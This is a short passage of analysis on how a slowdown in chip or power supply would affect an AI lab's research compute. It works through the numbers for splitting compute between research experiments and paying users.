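But Dean also gives 35% of the lab's compute to research experiments, several times as much as the AI researchers use. A chip slowdown may matter little if AI researchers can learn enough from small experiments or theory. But if they need large training runs to find out which ideas work, adding more researchers would only lengthen the wait for chips.

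The effect also depends on why growth slows. Suppose a lab divides its compute equally between research and paying users, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, and a power shortage limits total growth to 1.7 times in a year. If its users need twice as much compute, research compute can still grow 1.4 times. If they need three times as much and the lab serves them all, research compute has to shrink by 60%. If weak demand causes the slowdown instead, the lab may have idle chips it has already agreed to pay for. It could give its researchers more compute than before, at least until it ran short of money.
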